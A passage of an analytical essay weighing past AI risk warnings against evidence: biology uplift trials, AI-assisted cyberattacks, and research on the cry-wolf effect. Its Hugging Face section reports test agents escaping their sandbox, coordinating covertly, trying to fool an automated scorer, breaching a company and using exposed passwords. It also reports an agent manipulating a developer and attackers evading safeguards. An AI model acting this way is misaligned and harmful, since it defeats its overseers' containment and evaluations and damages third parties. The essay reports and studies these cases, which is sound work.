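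Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers said that with 100 participants they could have detected only very large effects, and they described the result as "at most a mild uplift". Participants found more using the internet alone than the researchers had expected, which leaves less for AI to add.

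A critic of the 2023 warning could reasonably cite both studies as evidence that the danger was not present at the time. They are weak evidence against the forecast, because Amodei had described the models of 2023 as incomplete and unreliable, and his forecast was about 2025 or 2026. RAND itself soon published the opposite view of newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Examples can show that a model gives good answers, but measuring how much more it helps than a search engine requires a comparison group.

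### The laboratory trial

Planning an attack is much easier than doing the laboratory work, which takes manual skill and the judgement to notice when something has gone wrong. Before 2026, researchers had tested AI's help with such work only on a very small scale. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot for larger studies, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked people with no laboratory experience to complete a complex but common procedure.

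Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, ran the first large trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

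Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three tasks formed the core of the process: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people in each group would complete all three. The staff who checked the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

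Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If one more person with AI had finished, the two rates would have been nearly equal. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

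The trial's result was so uncertain because far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had chosen its size on the assumption that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the result. The median forecaster expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, and its last column gives the chance that a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant benefit.

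| Scenario | Finishers without AI (of 76) | Finishers with AI (of 77) | Chance of detecting the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team planned for | 14 | 31 | about 90% |
| Median forecast | 9 | 21 | not given |
| AI triples the odds of finishing | 5 | 13 | 73% |
| AI doubles the odds of finishing | 5 | 9 or 10 | 36% |
| What happened | 5 | 4 | none to detect |

If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times out of three. But if 27% of novices could finish with AI, about 21 people should have done so, and a result of only four would be very unlikely. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not let a large share of novices do this work.

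Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using one statistical model for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the odds that AI helped at least a little at about six to one.

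Hong and colleagues had not planned this combined analysis before the trial, but added it because so few people had finished. It is a reasonable way to get more information from scarce data, but it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison because researchers have many choices when they analyse data afterwards. Saying the trial found that AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful overstates the result, as does saying it found AI useless.

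AI did not help more partly because models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, and a novice usually can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

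### What a null result can rule out

A *null result* is a finding of no statistically clear difference between groups. It does not prove that there is no difference. The confidence interval shows whether the data are still compatible with effects large enough to matter.

The forecasters judged that even a fivefold uplift would only about double the risk of an outbreak. The laboratory trial's interval has an upper limit of 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold effect for novices using the models of mid-2025. It does not exclude a doubling of the success rate, but by the forecasters' reckoning that would raise the risk of an outbreak by much less. This result should have made people who had expected a large immediate danger from novices less worried.

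Among the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The superforecasters had come closest on the trial, with a median forecast of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The differences between the groups are uncertain because the groups were small, but it is still surprising that the people who knew the laboratory work best were the most mistaken about how easily a beginner could do it.

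The trial also covered only some of the ways AI could help an attacker. The researchers made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by simplifying some tasks. They also did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one complete project. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions or get help from other people, which made the work harder. It is not obvious which way these differences bias the results overall.

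In a post for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, says he thinks it may underestimate AI's usefulness in the real world, since users may take months to learn to use a model well. For example, four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model to spot what was going wrong. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at the cell task. Righetti still takes the trial as evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had thought.

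### A large effect at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, including multiple-choice questions about virology, questions requiring written answers, and long tasks that required programming. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered the multiple-choice and written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and most of them did one long task, with or without AI.

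Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that they got four times as many answers right. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. If people without AI get 20% of answers right, their odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 1.04, which is a success rate of about 51%, or roughly two and a half times the rate without AI. The researchers also said that performance rose about fourfold in the most extreme case, which makes sense only if the typical improvement was smaller.

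This is still a large effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had experts' scores. This comparison is less reliable, because on most of the sets the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats both February studies as randomised trials. This is only partly right for the computer study, in which the ten non-scientists alternated between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions posted online. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for an effect of this size.

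The two studies' results differ because their tasks differed. Progress in AI can't explain the gap, since both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the computer study, a novice could do well by passing on the model's answer, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, someone still had to keep the cells alive. The laboratory trial also counted a person as successful only if they completed three demanding tasks, so any gains from AI on two of them didn't count if the person failed the third, whereas the computer study gave credit for each answer.

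The computer study shows that AI can give novices much of the knowledge that specialists have, but the laboratory trial shows that in mid-2025 this knowledge was rarely enough for them to succeed at the practical work. The more that making a weapon depends on knowledge rather than practical skill, the more worrying the first result is. Biosecurity experts have disagreed for years about how much each matters, and the virologists' poor forecasts suggest that some of them had underrated the practical difficulty.

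Machines may gradually take over some of the practical laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks that also require software skills, includes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot and the robot assembled DNA. Leading models matched or beat human experts on the benchmark as a whole. If such robots become cheap and widely available, a novice's lack of laboratory skill will protect the public less than it does now. But companies that rent out automated laboratories can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders.

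### Newer models and more skilled users

As of autumn 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the effect of AI the first time and may have overcorrected, since forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on written tests.

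The lack of trials with skilled users may be the more important gap. A novice needs help with almost everything, but a trained biologist entering an unfamiliar field might need only a few missing pieces, can recognise bad advice, and already knows how to work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that AI's benefit may depend on how much the user already knows, and that experts may use it to move into neighbouring fields. Some biosecurity researchers go further and consider novice trials the wrong test, because they expect AI to make trained people dangerous first. However, trained people are few and many can already do harm, so AI may add less to the total risk by helping them than by creating new attackers.

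The evidence on experts comes mostly from written plans. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the differences in the early studies of 2024. The assessors did not judge any plan fully workable. The test supports the view that newer models give experts more help, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and planning is easier than carrying out the plan.

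In June 2026, Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stating that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim about well-resourced actors is narrower than Amodei's fear in 2023 that AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack. Groups with money, equipment and trained staff are dangerous, but few such groups exist, and some could have made progress without AI.

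### Safeguards before proof

AI companies acted without waiting for the laboratory trial. Anthropic introduced protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, but it had some evidence of risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model had given novices notable help in planning how to acquire a biological weapon in the company's own trials, and this contributed to the decision. Earlier trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants. Two months later, OpenAI also took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology.

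The laboratory trial did not show that these safeguards were unnecessary. It included Claude Opus 4 without its filters and found no clear benefit to novices on the main measure. If novices working alone in a laboratory had been the only worry, this would be a good argument for relaxing the safeguards. But the companies also had to consider trained users and organised groups, and the trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

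The slowness of trials is another argument for acting early. Righetti reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four leading models while it was running. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A company that waited for a trial before building safeguards would have sold several generations of models in the meantime, and would then have had to build the safeguards in a hurry. He suspects that early safeguards are worthwhile because developers can improve them and reduce the number of legitimate questions they block. He proposes running a large trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

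His proposal depends on companies being able to tighten safeguards after release. They can do this for a model that users reach only through the company's servers. They can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so for open models a trial that arrives six months late may be useless. Finding people who can run such trials is a harder problem than paying for them. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives as the cost of one of the leading sets of written biology questions.

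Written tests used to be a cheaper way to rule out danger. As long as models knew less than experts, a company could cite the scores to argue that its model was safe. That argument failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Companies now had high scores, but nobody knew what they meant in practice. Activating safeguards as a precaution was sensible, provided that the company was honest about what it didn't know and willing to loosen them if better evidence showed they were unnecessary.

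### Scoring the 2023 testimony

Amodei's claim about capability should be judged separately from any claim about attacks. The laboratory trial began just before his prediction window opened in July 2025 and ended in the window's second month, so it tests whether he was right at the start of the window. It provides little evidence about the models available when the window closed a year later.

He was largely right about knowledge. By the first half of 2025, models answered hard virology questions better than most specialists, and the novices in the computer study could draw on that ability. His forecast that models would fill in all the missing steps is harder to defend. The models of 2025 and 2026 filled in many more steps than the few that 2023 models could, but models were still giving people wrong sequences in the summer of 2025, and experts with AI did not write a fully workable plan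 in Anthropic's own 2026 test.

Nobody has confirmed his further claim, that this knowledge would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack. The best experiment points against it for novices using models from mid-2025. For 2026 there is a narrower claim about well-resourced groups, made by Anthropic, the company he runs. If a repeat of the trial with models from early 2026 found that a quarter of novices could complete the core tasks with AI, and still only one in twenty without it, his claim would look much stronger. If the result were again four people against five, it would be fair to say that he had been wrong about the date.

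He also spoke only of a "substantial risk" and gave no number. Someone who meant a one-in-three chance would expect the harm not to appear two times out of three. Almost any result is compatible with a risk of unstated size, which protects him from being refuted but also limits the credit he can claim. A numerical forecast would have been much more useful to the senators, for example a 40% chance that novices with AI would succeed at twice the rate of novices without it.

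He did not predict an attack, so there is no prediction to score. No large-scale biological attack carried out with AI's help had become public by the end of the period, which some critics may count against him. But biological attacks were very rare before AI. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero.

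Safeguards on the models are unlikely to be the main reason no attack has occurred, although supporters of the warning might credit them. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models despite their safeguards. However, some participants had experience testing AI systems, and the information they needed was probably less dangerous than what the strictest filters block. The more likely reasons for the absence of an attack are that few people want to carry one out and that the practical work remains very difficult.

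In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of possible biological misuse, with a caveat about intent, and scientists were divided over the report. Such cases do not count as attacks. They could show that people with bad intentions seek help from AI, but a legitimate researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, and it may not be possible to tell from a record of the conversation which of them asked it. Even if bad intent were proven, knowing whether the help was useful would require finding out what the person then did in a laboratory.

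## Cyberattacks: little evidence in 2024, real incidents by 2026

AI can do more of a cyberattack than of a biological attack, which requires physical work such as keeping cells alive. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a model that can write and run software can in principle carry out all of it. Yet in early 2024 AI companies reported that AI gave hackers little that they could not get elsewhere. By the end of 2025 hackers linked to China had used AI to do most of the work in a spying campaign. In July 2026 a swarm of *AI agents*, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one, broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. The early evidence was accurate at the time but went out of date within about two years.

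### What attackers gained from AI in early 2024

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to governments, two to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups had mostly looked up public information, translated documents, found errors in code and done basic programming. Some had also drafted text that was probably meant for *phishing*, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. The company concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond publicly available tools without AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day, said attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". Neither company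 had yet seen any particularly novel attacks that relied on it.

The two companies had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since OpenAI sold the model and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. They could also see only the accounts they had identified. Still, the hackers using those accounts were skilled and had government backing, so they were well placed to discover whether GPT-4 was a powerful tool for cyberattacks.

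Three weeks earlier, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, had published a forecast that looked further ahead. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. Its forecasts of uplift, shown below, use a scale that rises from minimal to moderate, then plain "uplift", then significant.

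| Stage of an attack | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Less skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | moderate | moderate | uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | uplift | uplift | significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal | moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network once inside | minimal | minimal | none |
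| Stealing data | uplift | uplift | uplift |

So the official view in early 2024 was that AI already helped attackers a little and would soon help them more, especially with deception. The NCSC said its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the period. In a follow-up assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools for breaking into networks would reach a wider range of state and non-state attackers.

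### Misuse by states and criminals

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations that September and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The model also hindered the hackers with mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

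AI did far more in this campaign than the translation and debugging of early 2024. The campaign is less informative about uplift, because a state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, given more staff or time. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account. If the account is right, the NCSC's forecast was too low on at least one point. The agency expected AI to give such groups minimal uplift in moving through victims' networks, but AI did much of that work in this campaign, which fell within the forecast's two-year period.

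Everyday misuse changed more slowly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) still described attackers as typically combining AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. By September the cases were more serious. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers at Google and Anthropic had just described several new cases of state-backed and profit-seeking hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. Anthropic had repeatedly seen attackers switch to open models when Claude's safeguards got in their way.

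Company reports cover only what companies notice and choose to publish, so tests by a government body are a useful check. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a simulated attack on a company's network, which takes 32 steps from first inspection to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

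### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal network and moved through it over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use to log in. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. The company did not know whose AI was responsible, but described the intruder as the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting.

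Five days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was a group of its own models and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). Its researchers had been measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, could hack. For the test they had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that protect the public versions. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access, but the models found a way out. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

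OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They found, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists the scale of the cooperation first among the things she had been very wrong about. OpenAI had first described the models as fixated on obtaining the test's solutions, but the investigation found, according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated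 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. For the earlier weeks, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own report. That report does acknowledge that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found that the models had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services.

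Public warnings about AI and hacking had mostly been about criminals or hostile governments using a model. At Hugging Face no person chose the target, so the incident was closer to the loss of control that Amodei had called abstract and distant in 2023. It is strong evidence that AI agents can break into a real company and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test and deliberately reduced their safeguards. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress also noted that researchers had set the models roughly 200 impossible tasks, and that the agents tried to get around them instead of failing.

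Developers other than OpenAI had this problem too. Down To Earth lists a similar incident at Meta and three organisations that Anthropic's Claude breached during cybersecurity tests. It also describes an agent tested by the AI Security Institute that invented identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code. Because there were several cases in a few months, the July incident is hard to attribute to one company's carelessness.

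Safeguards also hindered the response to the intrusion. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attacker's records with leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own computers. Companies had adopted those filters largely because of warnings about hacking, but the attacking models ran without them. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures.

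### No mass damage so far

As of early October 2026, nobody had publicly reported an AI-run cyberattack that killed people or did damage across an economy. Commentators on both sides still described such an attack as a future event. Nothing made public about the Hugging Face incident comes close to the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei accepts that the incident hurt no one but argues that a similar level of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intend) could have been catastrophic.

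The absence of mass damage is less reassuring for cyberattacks than it would be for a harm with no precedent. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments attributed to Russia's military, did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, by a US government estimate, without any help from AI. Attacks on that scale are rare, so a year or two without one is little evidence of whether AI has made them more likely.

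### Whether the incidents restored belief

Some people who had warned about AI claimed vindication even before the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and pointed to the security flaws that Mythos Preview could find. He added that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. He was using a warning that had come true to support others that had not been settled, which is spillover in reverse. The argument has some force, because Mythos Preview's abilities show how quickly models can improve. But success at hacking is weak evidence about laboratory work, where novices' practical difficulties were the main obstacle in 2025.

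After July, OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the wider AI community, and Cotra called it a major one that might be the last. These are judgements by a developer and by an investigator who already took the risk seriously. Outsiders were more divided, partly because the next warnings were about human extinction and many people judged them together with the cyber warnings. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger that AI would kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of that at about 10% within a decade.

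A commentator for GZERO Media, which covers world politics, accepted that AI was making it easier than ever for hackers to exploit old software, and expected it to cause crises that could kill people. The article cited Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that China had used it to watch the Uyghur minority. But the commentator found the argument that AI could cause human extinction vague, and suspected that AI companies preparing to go public had financial reasons to describe their products as all-powerful. Mark Honigsbaum, who writes about pandemics, reported the same suspicion among sceptics in *Regulate or die!* (2026), without endorsing it.

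The bluntest criticism came on 8 October from a campaign against the AI industry. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) argued that technology executives had warned for years of mass unemployment and loss of control, and that "None of that has come to pass". It also cited Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's old prediction of a man on Mars, but these were promises about other technologies and are poor evidence about AI and hacking. The essay leaves out the Hugging Face attack, the most obvious counterexample to its claim about loss of control. Jones does agree that rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure is a serious risk, and he wants regulation. He objects that exaggeration has left the public unable to tell which warnings to believe. The executives had lost credibility with him, but he still saw the rules they were calling for as legitimate.

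This commentary doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, and people who publish essays about AI may differ from the public. Among these writers, the incidents seem to have led to wide acceptance that AI makes cyberattacks faster and more capable, but to have done much less to persuade them of claims about extinction.

### A botnet within six to twelve months

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Starting from the Hugging Face attack, he worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least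 twenty times the damage NotPetya caused.

Counted from the essay's date, the window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. As in 2023, Amodei described what AI could be capable of and did not forecast an attack. Some press coverage again shortened his claim. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, wrote that a stronger swarm could seize computers across the internet "within half a year", which is only the early end of the range.

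Security specialists challenged the claim within days. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost. An ordinary botnet runs cheaply on the devices it hijacks, but AI agents need a lot of computing power. The developer of a commercial model can cut attackers off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing themselves. This is a good reason to doubt a lasting takeover, though hijacked data centres might supply some of the computing. It is a weaker reason to doubt a short, very destructive attack. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage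 by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

Amodei's critics also objected that he had not shown his reasoning. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* compares his claim with a fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead in 1945. No comparable calculation exists for a botnet, because the risk depends on how fast models improve and how quickly people patch their software. But Amodei could have said how many computers a swarm would have to control, for how long and against what defences. Most outsiders cannot test the strongest models, so they depend on the developers for such details.

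Without them, it will be hard to judge the warning in September 2027. If no botnet has appeared, critics will call the warning false, and supporters can reply that he spoke only of capability or that companies improved their containment in time. OpenAI has already promised tighter limits on internet access, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. A fairer test would be to run a swarm of the best models available in mid-2027 against a large simulated network with realistic defences, after deciding what share of the network the swarm must control, and for how long, to count as a takeover. Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be well placed to run that test.

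## How people respond to warnings that do not come true

If no AI-run botnet has taken over the internet by September 2027, some of the people who heard Amodei's warning may take his next one less seriously. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*: people respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory alarms and weather warnings. It suggests that the effect is real, but that many people still heed some kinds of warning after false alarms. Studies of COVID-19 projections and of disinformation are closer to AI policy, but they mostly measure how people react to a message on one day, not how their belief changes in the years after a warning.

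### Alarms in the laboratory

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, cites Shlomo Breznitz's work from the 1980s for the idea that false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, and reviews later experiments. In one, people responded more slowly to an alarm system the more often it gave false alarms. In another, drivers complied more with in-car warning systems that gave fewer false alarms.

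Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Students tended to respond about as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching, though some took an all-or-nothing approach. Matching is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random three in four is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

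Unlike the villagers in the fable, people who roughly match their response to an alarm's record do not stop listening altogether. LeClerc also cites evidence that people tolerate false alarms better when they can recognise the cause.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Weather forecasters accept many false alarms because missing a storm is worse. The US National Weather Service found that 75% of its tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms, meaning nobody confirmed a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. If false alarms made people ignore warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, people in the areas with the most tornadoes would have stopped listening long ago.

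Some people do seem to pay less attention to warnings after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, modeled deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. This is the strongest field evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it is based on casualties rather than on what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the model missed.

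Surveys disagree about whether false alarms weaken people's responses to warnings. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people in places with higher false-alarm ratios noticed more false alarms, and that this lowered their trust in the National Weather Service. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) cite this result and two studies of whether people intend to take shelter. Trainor and colleagues found weaker intentions where the local false-alarm ratio was higher, while Lindell and colleagues found no effect.

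Trainor's team also found that residents' impressions of the false alarm ratio did not follow the actual ratio. This conflicts with Ripberger and colleagues' explanation that people notice the errors and then lose trust. If residents don't know how often their local warnings fail, something else about those places may explain why they shelter less. People's definitions of a false alarm also vary widely, according to *False Alarm Understanding and Perception*, which describes more than 1,000 telephone interviews after 17 weather events. If a tornado strikes the next county, one person may call the warning a false alarm while another considers it correct.

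The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to evacuate for later hurricanes, even though evacuating is much more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement. Dow (1998) presented research with Susan Cutter on how people respond to repeated evacuation orders. According to LeClerc's summary, the people they studied preferred to judge the danger for themselves, and objected less to false alarms than to official warnings that they believed ignored their personal situation. An earlier analysis by Baker found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again in a later emergency. But Burnside (2006) found that earlier false alarms are often a factor in decisions to stay.

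People may forgive mistaken hurricane warnings more easily because they can see on the news that the storm existed and turned away. They have no such explanation when a siren sounds by mistake. In the town of Carnation, where a dam-failure siren has repeatedly gone off in error, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. An unfulfilled AI warning can resemble either case. After 2024, people could see that deepfakes existed and had fooled few voters, much like a storm that missed. A warning about human extinction is more like the siren, because people have no comparable event to observe.

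### Fewer false alarms or stated probabilities

A forecaster who wants to keep the public's trust could warn less often or tell people how likely the danger is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that compared the two. In it, 388 students, 354 of whom were included in the analysis, played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting them cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $5,000 penalty. Salting therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, because a 20% chance of a $5,000 penalty costs an average of $1,000.

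A computer program advised most participants on whether to salt. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the program recommended salt. Lowering this threshold produced more false alarms, while raising it made the program miss more of the 18 freezing nights. Half of the groups with advice also saw the probability of freezing. Participants rated their trust from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

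| Chance of freezing needed for advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

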